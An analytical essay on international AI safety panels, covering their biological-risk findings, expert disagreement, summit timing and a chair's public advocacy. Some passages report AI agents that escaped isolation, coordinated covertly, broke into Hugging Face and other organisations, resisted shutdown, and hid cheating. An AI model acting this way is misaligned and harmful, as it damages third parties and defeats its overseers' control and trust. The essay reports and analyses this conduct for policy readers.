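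Scenarios are better for testing a policy than for predicting the future. Suppose a government plans a five-year programme to retrain office workers. The programme could work well if AI progress slows, but if progress accelerates, AI may be able to do the new jobs before the first group has finished training. A minister can learn this without knowing which scenario will come true, and might then choose shorter courses. A government that adopts a policy suited to only one of the four scenarios should know that it is gambling on that one.

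### How the claim about biological weapons changed

Small differences in the reports' wording can matter a great deal, as their treatment of biological weapons shows. Each document in the series gives a slightly different answer to whether a chatbot could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus or toxin.

In the May 2024 interim report, Bengio and his team wrote that there was "no strong evidence" that current AI systems posed this risk. The few available studies did not clearly show that a chatbot helped people obtain dangerous organisms more easily than an internet search did. They added that larger future threats had hardly been studied and were "hard to rule out".

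The first full edition, in January 2025, expressed more concern. It described new experiments in which an AI system's plans for producing biological weapons were sometimes better than those of human experts with internet access. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. The report also noted that building such a weapon would still require substantial resources and skill.

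The first key update of 2025, in October, linked AI's progress in science to the risk of biological weapons and described new safeguards that developers had adopted as a precaution. The second, in November, reported that three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because, after running their own tests, they could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

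Bengio and colleagues put that statement in the executive summary of the 2026 edition, in the words "could not exclude the possibility". A box later in the report gives each company's reasons:

- OpenAI treated two of its 2025 products as having "High capability" and called this a "precautionary approach", because it lacked "definitive evidence".
- Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections. Its tests had not clearly shown that the model had reached the danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would.
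- Google DeepMind added protections after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an early warning, which is a lower bar than the danger threshold itself.

None of the three companies claimed to have shown that its model would enable a novice to make a weapon.

Between 2024 and 2026, the headline claim changed from a lack of strong evidence of danger to a lack of proof of safety. Both claims can be true at once, and in 2025 they probably were. The evidence had become more worrying, because the best models now matched or beat experts on many written tests, but the writers had also changed which gap in the evidence they put first. A minister who compares only the two summaries may think that researchers discovered a danger between them.

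The UN Panel's July 2026 version states a finding and its uncertainty in the same sentence. According to the United Nations, studies show that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using engineered biological agents, but the actual extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". An official could support very different policies by quoting only one half of that sentence.

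### The evidence from laboratories

Researchers can test whether AI helps novices by giving it to some of them and not to others, then comparing the results. They call the difference "uplift". Such studies are rare in biology because teaching people to make weapons may be illegal, even for research, and publishing the results could help people who want to cause harm. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some relevant data is also classified.

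Only one study published by the end of 2025 found substantial uplift. Anthropic ran it on its own models, and the participants wrote plans for obtaining a weapon but did no laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues note that the earlier studies, whose results were less worrying, had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that newer models had quickly made those studies out of date.

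In 2026 the research group Active Site published a larger trial, too late for the report to include. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

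Those percentages amount to four people and five, since the groups were about equal in size. So few people finished that the comparison is weak evidence about small or moderate effects. A standard calculation gives a plausible range for the true difference, from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. A rise of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, although that gap could be due to chance.

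The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make most novices competent virologists. It doesn't rule out that they gave some help, and it can't show what later models would do. It also suggests that high scores on written tests overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory, where a beginner has to keep cells alive as well as know the right answer. Critics of the 2026 report could fairly cite the trial against the report's more worrying passages, but not as proof that the companies' safeguards were unnecessary.

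### Why "could not rule out" is not "found"

When a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, the results may show that the model clearly gives meaningful help, show that it clearly doesn't, or be inconclusive. "Could not rule out" describes an inconclusive result, which often occurs because the test was designed to clear weak models. If a model can't answer basic questions about viruses, the company can safely conclude that it won't help anyone make one. If the model answers them as well as an expert does, the test doesn't establish whether it is dangerous.

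Such a result is still informative, but how informative depends on how often the test fails to clear a harmless model. Suppose the test never clears a dangerous model, and a company thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance its new model would meaningfully help novices. If the test also fails to clear half of all harmless models, a result of "could not rule out" raises that probability to about 18%. If it fails to clear only one harmless model in ten, the same result raises it to about 53%.

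The companies' statements don't include that rate, and probably nobody knows it. A minister could still ask what result the company would have expected from a harmless model of similar general ability. If it would have expected much the same result, then it has learned almost nothing from the test, and its reason for the safeguards is caution. That may be a good reason, by Rudner's reasoning about how bad a mistake would be.

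The phrase also doesn't specify how bad the outcome would be or how many people would attempt it. A model might help a novice with one step of a long process but not with the hardest steps. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see serious obstacles in obtaining equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures.

### Bengio and LeCun

Uncertainty about biological risk comes mostly from missing studies, whereas leading researchers disagree about whether people could lose control of AI. Two of the most prominent are Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun has for years dismissed the fear that AI might escape human control.

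Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree less about present systems than their public arguments suggest. The 2024 interim report, which Bengio chaired, described a broad consensus that current AI lacked the abilities needed to escape control, and LeCun has often said much the same. Both men expect machines to surpass human intelligence eventually.

LeCun and Bengio disagree about how AI will reach human-level intelligence. LeCun thinks that language models, the technology behind chatbots, can't reach it, because they learn mostly from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that the debate about existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat. He expects engineers to make advanced AI safe as they build it, as they did with jet engines. Bengio thinks that dangerous systems could arrive before anyone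 knows how to control them, and that it would then be too late to learn by trial and error.

The interim report describes this split without naming the two men. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio's team wrote that the dispute was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the probability. Where research was lacking, the team added, expert opinion "can provide alternative guidance, but it cannot replace research".

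The interim report mentions that several hundred AI researchers signed a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio and Hinton signed it, but LeCun did not. The number of signatures shows that the worry isn't confined to a few eccentrics, but it isn't a measure of how probable the danger is. The interim report also points out that the statement doesn't mention loss of control.

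Some evidence since then supports Bengio's view. At the launch of the 2026 edition, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that researchers were now seeing empirical signs of them, such as deception and models that recognise when they are being tested. The United Nations report describes laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also shows scores on difficult tests still rising steeply, which counts against the view that progress with current methods was about to stall.

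A sceptic could accept all of this and still disagree with Bengio. An experiment can show that a model sometimes resists being shut down, but the model might lack the skill to succeed outside the laboratory, or a better design might remove the behaviour. LeCun objects that these systems learn poorly from the physical world, and high scores on written tests don't show otherwise. To narrow the dispute, each side would have to name in advance a result that would change its mind. The reports record each side's beliefs but don't list any such results.

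A panel can learn a lot by identifying the source of a disagreement, as one dispute in economics shows. The UN Panel cites a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and others forecast how much AI would add to growth in American productivity. The economists' median was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when all the forecasters assumed the same speed of AI progress, because they disagreed about how the labour market would absorb AI. A finance minister who knows this can focus on how quickly firms reorganise rather than on when the next model will arrive.

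Neither AI panel gives readers that much detail about disagreements among its own members. The 2024 interim report says that its contributors continued to disagree "on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition says only that contributors "differ on some points" and share a belief in constructive scientific discussion. The UN Panel's report represents a "broad consensus". Its disclaimer says that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell whether one of the 40 members doubted a finding or 15 did.

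### Do panels understate risk or overstate it?

Critics have accused scientific panels of both understating and overstating risk. The charge of understatement comes mainly from climate research. In 2013 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and several colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear looking alarmist more than they fear looking complacent. A well-known example is the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise. The IPCC left out the possible effects of ice sheets flowing faster into the sea because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to quantify it. Many readers took the resulting range as complete.

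An AI panel could make the same mistake. It can draw only on published research, and Bengio and colleagues say that developers withhold some results on biological risk because they are too sensitive. Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the United Nations, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. But this is evidence about abilities, and it doesn't follow that experts underestimate harm by the same amount, because a model can do very well on a test and change little in practice, as the trial with 153 novices showed.

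The International AI Safety Report is under less pressure to compromise than the IPCC, because governments and reviewers can't make its writers drop an alarming sentence. But that freedom also opens it to the accusation that it overstates the risks, since the writers' own outlook matters more and the Chair, Bengio, chooses them. By a rough count of the affiliations in the 2026 edition, eight of the 33 writers under him work at organisations that deal mainly with the dangers or governance of advanced technology, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. People who join such organisations usually believe that the dangers are serious. Hinton, who shares many of Bengio's fears, was a senior adviser. LeCun is not listed as a contributor, although Meta, where he was chief AI scientist until late 2025, reviewed the draft.

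These affiliations don't prove bias, though they are a fair reason for suspicion. Specialists in a danger usually know the most about it, so it is normal for an expert panel to include them. The contributors also include sceptics, among them Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Bengio and colleagues report findings that an alarmist would have played down. They write in the executive summary that early evidence shows no effect of AI on overall employment, and in the section on biological weapons that earlier studies found little or no uplift.

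Both biases can also occur in the same document. A panel might overstate a risk by giving it a whole chapter, then understate it by hedging every sentence in that chapter. Ireland's nominee complained about the tone of the 2024 interim report, and tone depends as much on what writers select as on the accuracy of each claim. A report with no errors in any sentence could still mislead readers about which dangers matter most.

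The best test of either accusation would be a track record, but nobody can compile one from words such as "likely" and "may". Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. If an AI panel attached probabilities to even twenty claims in each edition, outsiders could do something similar after a few years. If events that the panel called 30% likely happened most of the time, it would have been understating their likelihood, and if they almost never happened, it would have been overstating it. Forecasts of test scores and adoption rates would be easy to check. Forecasts of catastrophes would not, because catastrophes are rare, but a panel that proved reliable on the ordinary questions would have earned some trust on the others.

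## Publishing to a summit's calendar

A carefully worded finding can still be out of date when a minister reads it, partly because publication follows the diplomatic calendar. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report both come out shortly before an international meeting, regardless of the state of the research at the time.

### Why the reports come out before summits

A summit gives a panel a deadline it can't move. More than 100 people contribute to the International AI Safety Report, and new research appears every week, so there is always a reason to write another draft. In May 2024, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit set the next deadline when they wrote in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that they looked forward to the final report "ahead of" the Paris summit. The UN Panel has even less choice, because the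 General Assembly's terms, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* summarises, require it to present one report a year to the Global Dialogue.

Summits also attract ministers. Over 60 ministers went to Geneva in July 2026, among delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. An adviser who can't get a minister to read about AI in an ordinary week can put a three-page summary in the minister's briefing folder for the flight.

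Negotiators need something to cite, because governments that disagree about a danger may find it easier to refer to an outside text than to agree on a description of their own. Once a declaration mentions a report, officials at home can quote that mention when they ask for staff or money.

Meeting a summit's deadline leaves less time for the work, though. When the UN Panel first met, in March 2026, the Dialogue was four months away. In a speech that the UN published as *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres told the members that they were in "a race against time". They had to agree on working methods, choose priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. Richardson, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1*, writes that the seven working groups spent six weeks debating the evidence.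 The Panel called the result preliminary. If it could have chosen its own date, it might have published its methods first, as its critics at Umeå University wanted.

### What the meetings did with the reports

| Report | Published | Meeting | Days between | Closing document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim International AI Safety Report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | 4 | Ministers noted the report and looked forward to the final version |
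| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 12 | Apparently no mention |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 19 February 2026 | 16 | No mention |
| UN Panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | 5 | No negotiated text, but a summary by the co-chairs in September |

The warmest reception went to the interim report at Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union noted its publication and resolved to support more reports like it. In diplomacy, "noting" a report is weaker than "welcoming" it. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming and would agree only to "note" it. Governments had approved its summary line by line two months earlier, so even formal approval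 doesn't guarantee that governments will welcome a report.

Ten of the countries at Seoul, including the United States and Britain, joined the European Union in going further. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they said they intended to use assessments such as this one "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". "Where appropriate" lets each government decide when to do so, and China joined neither text. No later summit declaration seems to contain as strong a statement about either panel's work.

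The ministers' statement also lists dangers that the interim report covers, such as AI systems that help someone make a biological weapon or that evade human oversight. This overlap is weak evidence that the published report influenced the statement, because diplomats usually work on such texts for weeks and they had the report for only four days. Some of its content may have reached the negotiators earlier through the governments' nominees, who had commented on drafts.

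The Paris summit shows how little a last-minute report can do for negotiators. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) printed a draft of the summit's statement dated 30 January, the day after the report's first full edition came out. Transformer criticised the draft for not addressing predictions by the heads of AI companies that human-level AI was only a few years away. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments finished approving a text on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The final statement praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but it appears not to mention the report they had produced.

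*AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports that the United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement. Their reasons seem to have been nearly opposite. Britain, which had paid for most of the work on the report, complained that the statement contained too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. JD Vance, the US Vice-President, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

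The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi a year later, never mentions the report's second edition, though that edition had seemed better placed than the first. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase the report, and India's technology minister contributed another foreword. The declaration is mostly about access to AI, economic growth, skills, energy and scientific research, and doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

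Ninety countries now endorse that declaration, including China, Britain and the United States, which had declined to back the report. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as the summit's other tangible output. Countries may be more willing to sign a text that leaves risk out. But the US government had also changed since Seoul, so comparing the two summits can't show whether this is true.

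The UN Panel's report had the most prominent place of the four. Bengio and Ressa presented it at the start of the Geneva Dialogue, and delegates took up its findings in four themed discussions, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. But in the hours set aside for governments and agencies, each speaker had three minutes before the organisers cut the microphone, which was enough time to state a national position but not to examine a finding. Richardson, who attended for a religious forum, estimates that about 150 people spoke.

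Governments did not negotiate a closing text in Geneva. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their own summary in September. In the outline on a UN website, they name four areas where views were converging:

- the promise of AI, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular
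- the need for international cooperation

All four areas also appear in the Panel's report. But the Panel had also warned that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous AI systems, a finding that The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* lists first. None of the four areas directly concerns that problem. Both documents are so broad that a government can find support in either for whatever it already wanted to discuss.

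Some governments have more time to read a report than the gap between publication and meeting suggests. The 29 countries with a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel could see a draft of the 2026 International AI Safety Report well before February. The UN Panel has no such stage, so most delegations to Geneva probably had only the five days, including a weekend. Large delegations can divide a long document among several specialists, which isn't possible for an ambassador from a small country who covers AI along with fisheries and human rights.

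### How fast a capability figure ages

Delegates who did read the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues in New Delhi were reading about older systems, because it drew on evidence published before December 2025. One of its headline findings was that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer "about half an hour", up from under 10 minutes a year before.

The research organisation METR tracks this ability by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks, testing AI agents on the same tasks, and estimating how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops below a chosen level. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's figure comparable to the report's half hour had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026, roughly six times as long. The comparison is inexact because METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and both figures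 have wide margins of error.

A simple rule gives a sense of how quickly such a figure goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task AI agents can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months. If that continues, the true figure after *t* months is 2^(t/4) times the printed one. The table applies this to the half hour, counting from the start of December 2025:

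| Date | Months since the evidence ended | Factor | What half an hour would have become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication, February 2026 | 2 | 1.4 | 42 minutes |
| METR's update, May 2026 | 5 | 2.4 | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| One year after publication, February 2027 | 14 | 11 | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| The next summit in Geneva, June 2027 | 18½ | 25 | 12 hours 20 minutes |

So the figure was already somewhat low when the report came out. An official who relies on it in early 2027, without a newer edition, could be wrong by a factor of 11.

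The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's estimate in January 2026, for models released since 2024, was 89 days, which gives a factor of almost 28 after fourteen months. The report's own numbers imply slower growth. The figure rose from just under 10 minutes to half an hour in a year, roughly tripling, and that rate gives a factor of 3.6 after fourteen months. METR's measurement in May was well above what the four-month rule predicts, but some of the difference probably comes from the new tasks. A single strong model also can't establish a trend, and nobody knows whether the doubling will continue.

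Most of the report goes out of date much more slowly. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and that won't change by next year. Studies of employment take years to accumulate. User counts fall in between. Bengio and colleagues reported at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and five months later the UN Panel reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI, although the two definitions may differ.

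An official can adjust for some of this by checking when the evidence ended, which matters more than the date on the cover. The International AI Safety Report gives this date in its introduction. Claims about what AI systems can do are best read as a minimum, while claims about what they can't do warrant more suspicion because a single new model can overturn them.

### The loss-of-control statement and the July 2026 incidents

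The most important statement of this kind in the 2026 report is about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio and colleagues write in the executive summary that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks but are improving in relevant areas. Five months after publication, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

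The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated separately and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

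On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Some of these tests took place as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers.

The July incidents did not refute the report's statement, because they did not meet both parts of its definition of losing control. The first part, operating outside anyone's control, arguably applied for a time. OpenAI can hardly have been controlling an attack that it didn't know its agents were making, and it took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to them. The second part did not apply. Once OpenAI knew, it could act against the agents, which ran on its own models, and it appears to have succeeded. Anthropic's models were likewise still being tested at the company.

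The word "current" is also a problem. Bengio and colleagues were describing the AI systems of late 2025, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models from the following summer. Even a real loss of control in July 2026 would have shown only that the statement was out of date. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't help a minister who opened it in August and took "current" to mean August. A dated sentence would have been safer, such as "No AI system released before December 2025 has these capabilities."

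The incidents still make the sentence less reassuring than most readers would have found it. To escape human control permanently, a group of AI agents would need to get past the barriers around it, coordinate, break into outside computers, avoid notice and keep running after its developer tried to stop it. In July, OpenAI's agents did the first three and went unidentified for about a week. The last step has not been demonstrated, and it may be much harder than the others. Officials who had thought all five were distant possibilities should have changed their minds.

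The definition is also very demanding. It sets no limit on how long a developer may take to regain control, and whether a "clear path" existed may become obvious only afterwards. The ministers at Seoul used a broader description in 2024, when they recognised a severe risk in AI systems that can evade human oversight, including by getting round safeguards. Agents that leave their isolation and organise on an unauthorised message board fit that description well. A legislator who wants a law to cover incidents like those of July would do better to start from the Seoul wording than from the report's.

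Other findings from the same months held up well. The UN Panel wrote on 1 July, ten days before the attack began, that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues had warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. These findings identify missing assurances, so they stay true until someone provides those assurances, whereas the next model can overturn a finding that a danger is absent.

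### Short reports between the long ones

The International AI Safety Report's key updates and the UN Panel's thematic briefs are both attempts to keep expert reports from going out of date. The two key updates in 2025 were published without waiting for a summit, and the United Nations has promised more briefs as AI evolves.

Updates between editions would keep a panel's capability figures more current. Suppose a panel takes two months to publish its evidence and then waits a year for the next edition. If the measured capability doubles every four months, the panel's figures could be out by a factor of up to 11 before the next edition appears. If the panel also published an update every four months, with the same two-month delay, the error would be at most a factor of about 2.8. For this purpose, an update could be a single page of dated figures.

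The September brief on AI agents shows that publishing between annual reports helps governments keep up with events as well as numbers. Without it, the Panel would have given them nothing on the Hugging Face attack until the next annual report, some ten months after the incident.

These short reports get a lighter review, and even a full review misses errors. The writing team, the senior advisers and the governments' nominees all missed the error in the sentence about an AI agent finding 77% of vulnerabilities. Fewer reviewers with less time would presumably miss more. A brief on a recent incident also has to rely on very few sources. The OpenAI and METR accounts of the July attack had been public for less than four weeks when the Panel's brief came out, so other researchers had had little time to check them.

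The IPCC, by contrast, takes six or seven years over a full assessment, partly so that thousands of reviewers can comment and governments can approve the summary. Even the 2018 report on 1.5 degrees, one of its shorter special reports, came out almost three years after governments asked for it. This pace suits climate science, where the basic relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature barely changes while a report is being written. The four-month rule, applied over six years, would give a factor of more than 260,000. That number isn't a credible forecast, but it shows why a panel on AI can't copy the IPCC's timetable for claims about capabilities.

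The annual reports could cover different subjects on different schedules. The evidence on how well laws and other instruments for governing AI work is thin and won't double in four months, so a careful review every few years would lose little by being slow. Figures on coding ability could go in a frequent update, with a warning that only a few people had checked them. At present the reports cover both on the same schedule because the summit falls on one date.

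### When the host sets the agenda

Critics could object that none of this matters much, because the host government decides what delegates discuss at a summit. The names of the meetings support this objection. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. The report was a central product of the British summit, but the New Delhi declaration, which had seven themes, left it out. Yet the evidence for several risks had become stronger in the meantime, as Bengio said in February 2026.

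The objection is largely right about closing documents. Whether they mention a report seems to depend more on the host and the mood among governments than on anything the report's writers do. Extra reading time doesn't seem to help by itself, since the report published closest to its summit, Seoul, got the best reception and the one published furthest ahead, for New Delhi, wasn't mentioned.

But hosts are not solely responsible for a summit's agenda. In six months of consultations before Geneva, governments' top priority was building countries' capacity, while most other groups' was safety, according to IT-Online (2026). India's agenda was close to what many governments wanted. A finance minister whose country has almost no computing power may reasonably care more about getting some than about what the most advanced AI agents could do in California. A report that ignored this would lose readers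 in most of the world. The UN Panel's wider remit gives it an advantage in reaching them.

A summit can also draw attention to a report outside the formal declaration. Journalists cover a report more when it is tied to an event, and officials can informally discuss a finding that no government would put in a joint text. These effects are hard to measure, so it would be wrong to assume either that they are large or that they don't exist.

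In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) make the more basic criticism that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms long before the delegates met in Geneva, and that the Dialogue has no clear way of turning evidence into action. They add that the United States stayed away. Finlay (2026), who helped lead one of the Geneva sessions, is more hopeful in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. She writes that the Panel supplies the evidence and the Dialogue's job is to turn it into direction for policymakers. So far the Dialogue has produced a summary that no government had to agree to, which is closer to what Aneja and Gupta feared.

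Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that within about six weeks, G7 leaders met AI executives in Évian, the UN held its Dialogue, and the ITU held its own global AI summit. A minister who attends all of these has less time for any one report.

The second Global Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into the UN's review of digital policy in September 2027. For the first time since Seoul, governments may therefore have a reason to argue over what a scientific report says while they are still drafting.

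For that, the report has to arrive before the drafting is nearly finished. If the Panel again publishes five days before the Dialogue, it will probably be too late to influence much of the preparation. Publishing in early March instead would make its capability figures two months older on the day of the meeting. Under the four-month rule, capabilities would grow by a factor of 1.4 in that time, a small enough difference to accept so that negotiators have time to read the report. The General Assembly's terms fix where the Panel presents its report, but don't seem to prevent it from publishing earlier. If the full text isn't ready by then, the Panel could use one of its twice-yearly updates to the General Assembly to give governments the main findings.

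## What the chair says in public

Between reports, governments mostly hear from a panel's chair, in briefings, speeches and interviews. Yoshua Bengio has led both AI panels and also campaigns for AI laws. Neither panel may recommend a policy, yet in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the most advanced AI should require a licence. Officials who hear such a call need to know whether it is based on a panel's findings or on Bengio's own judgement.

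### Explaining, interpreting and advocating

A chair explains a report by restating its contents, interprets it by drawing an overall conclusion from its findings, and advocates by saying what governments or companies should do. Another contributor could accept every finding and still disagree with the chair's interpretation.

A chair asked about the July attack on Hugging Face could explain what happened ("AI agents left their test environment and broke into another company"), interpret it ("Companies are losing their grip on these systems"), or advocate a policy ("Governments should ban such tests"). Interpretation is the hardest of these to spot because it sounds like a statement of fact. The practical way to check a claim is to look for it in the report.

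In interviews, the chair both interprets the report and urges action. When the 2026 International AI Safety Report came out, Bengio told the publication Transformer that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. This is an interpretation, since the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. He added that slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which urges them to act but doesn't propose a specific action.

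Twice in the same interview he spoke explicitly as a researcher, not as chair. He said it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI, as they had on nuclear weapons. He also said, when asked, that he didn't know whether anyone would learn to control very powerful AI before it arrives. Transformer noted the change of role both times, so a careful reader could discount those answers as personal views.

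He also complained that the media and the public pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to build monopolies, or how politicians could use it to entrench themselves. His concern about monopolies went beyond the report he was launching, which has no section on market concentration.

Bengio and Maria Ressa were much stricter on 1 July, when they presented the UN Panel's preliminary report. Journalists repeatedly asked for recommendations, according to the UN's speech-recognition transcript. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and later that it would make the work "very politicized". A reporter from AFP, the French news agency, suggested that the IPCC had tried describing the problem for decades without success. Bengio replied that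 facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts.

In the same answer he said that he and Ressa were both active in policy debates outside the UN. So he proposed to keep those debates separate from his UN work, but never promised to stay silent in them.

That proved difficult even during the briefing. Ressa said she was speaking "not as a panel chair" before suggesting that citizens could act if their governments did not. But she made no such disclaimer when she said that governments should regulate the "persuasion and manipulation machinery" of online platforms instead of policing individual posts. She called this the report's strongest "directional claim". Ressa runs the news site Rappler and has campaigned on the subject for years. Either the report comes closer to recommending a policy than its rules allow, or she was advocating under the Panel's name.

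Bengio's written statement that day, quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*, was closer to the text. He said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

### The Security Council speech

The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that several members of the UN Panel spoke against apocalyptic talk about AI on 21 September. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate, and said that anyone who shouts very loudly invites others to shout back.

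Two days later he told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that a handful of companies and countries were "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate". His published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, contains all three kinds of statement. He explained that AI agents had escaped containment, attacked other systems and altered their answers to hide cheating. Calling the dangers "imminent" was an interpretation. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, the Panel had concluded in a brief on the same incidents, published that week, that nothing guarantees people can keep such agents reliably under control. Even without that guarantee, the danger could be years away. Bengio did acknowledge that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

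He then advocated several policies:

- Developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.
- Governments should license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power.
- Developers should have to carry liability insurance.
- They should report every security incident, using a definition that all countries share.

Bengio's rule would change the demand for proof most, because an inconclusive test would count against release. In 2025, three companies released models after tests that could not rule out help with biological weapons, and each decided for itself which safeguards were enough. Whether the developer or the public should bear the risk when tests are inconclusive is a question about values that the Panel's evidence doesn't settle.

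Insurers charge more to cover riskier companies, so insurance would give every developer a financial reason to be careful. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for a catastrophe caused by AI.

*Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls Bengio co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, though its opening sentence misstates his main proposal as licensing AI used in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. The Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, and the Chinese state agency's report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), also call him co-chair. In the published text of his remarks, Bengio neither mentions the Panel nor says that he is speaking for himself.

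It had gone differently a year earlier, at a Council debate in September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the chair as a professor and as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit research organisation he founded. Britain's representative still introduced him to the Council as chairman of the International AI Safety Report, according to the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025). A speaker can choose how he describes himself, but others may still introduce him by a more prestigious title.

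### The October letter and the CBS interview

On 13 October Bengio signed an open letter with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and many other scientists. AFP, carried by Boursorama, counted about 225 signatories from 21 countries. Reuters, cited in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), counted about 400 from 34. The list may have grown during the day.

The signatories called the summer's incidents an irresponsible failure to follow standard security practice. For now, they want companies to keep models with hacking abilities physically disconnected from the internet. In the longer run, they want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Both agencies introduced Bengio as a pioneer of AI and mentioned neither panel.

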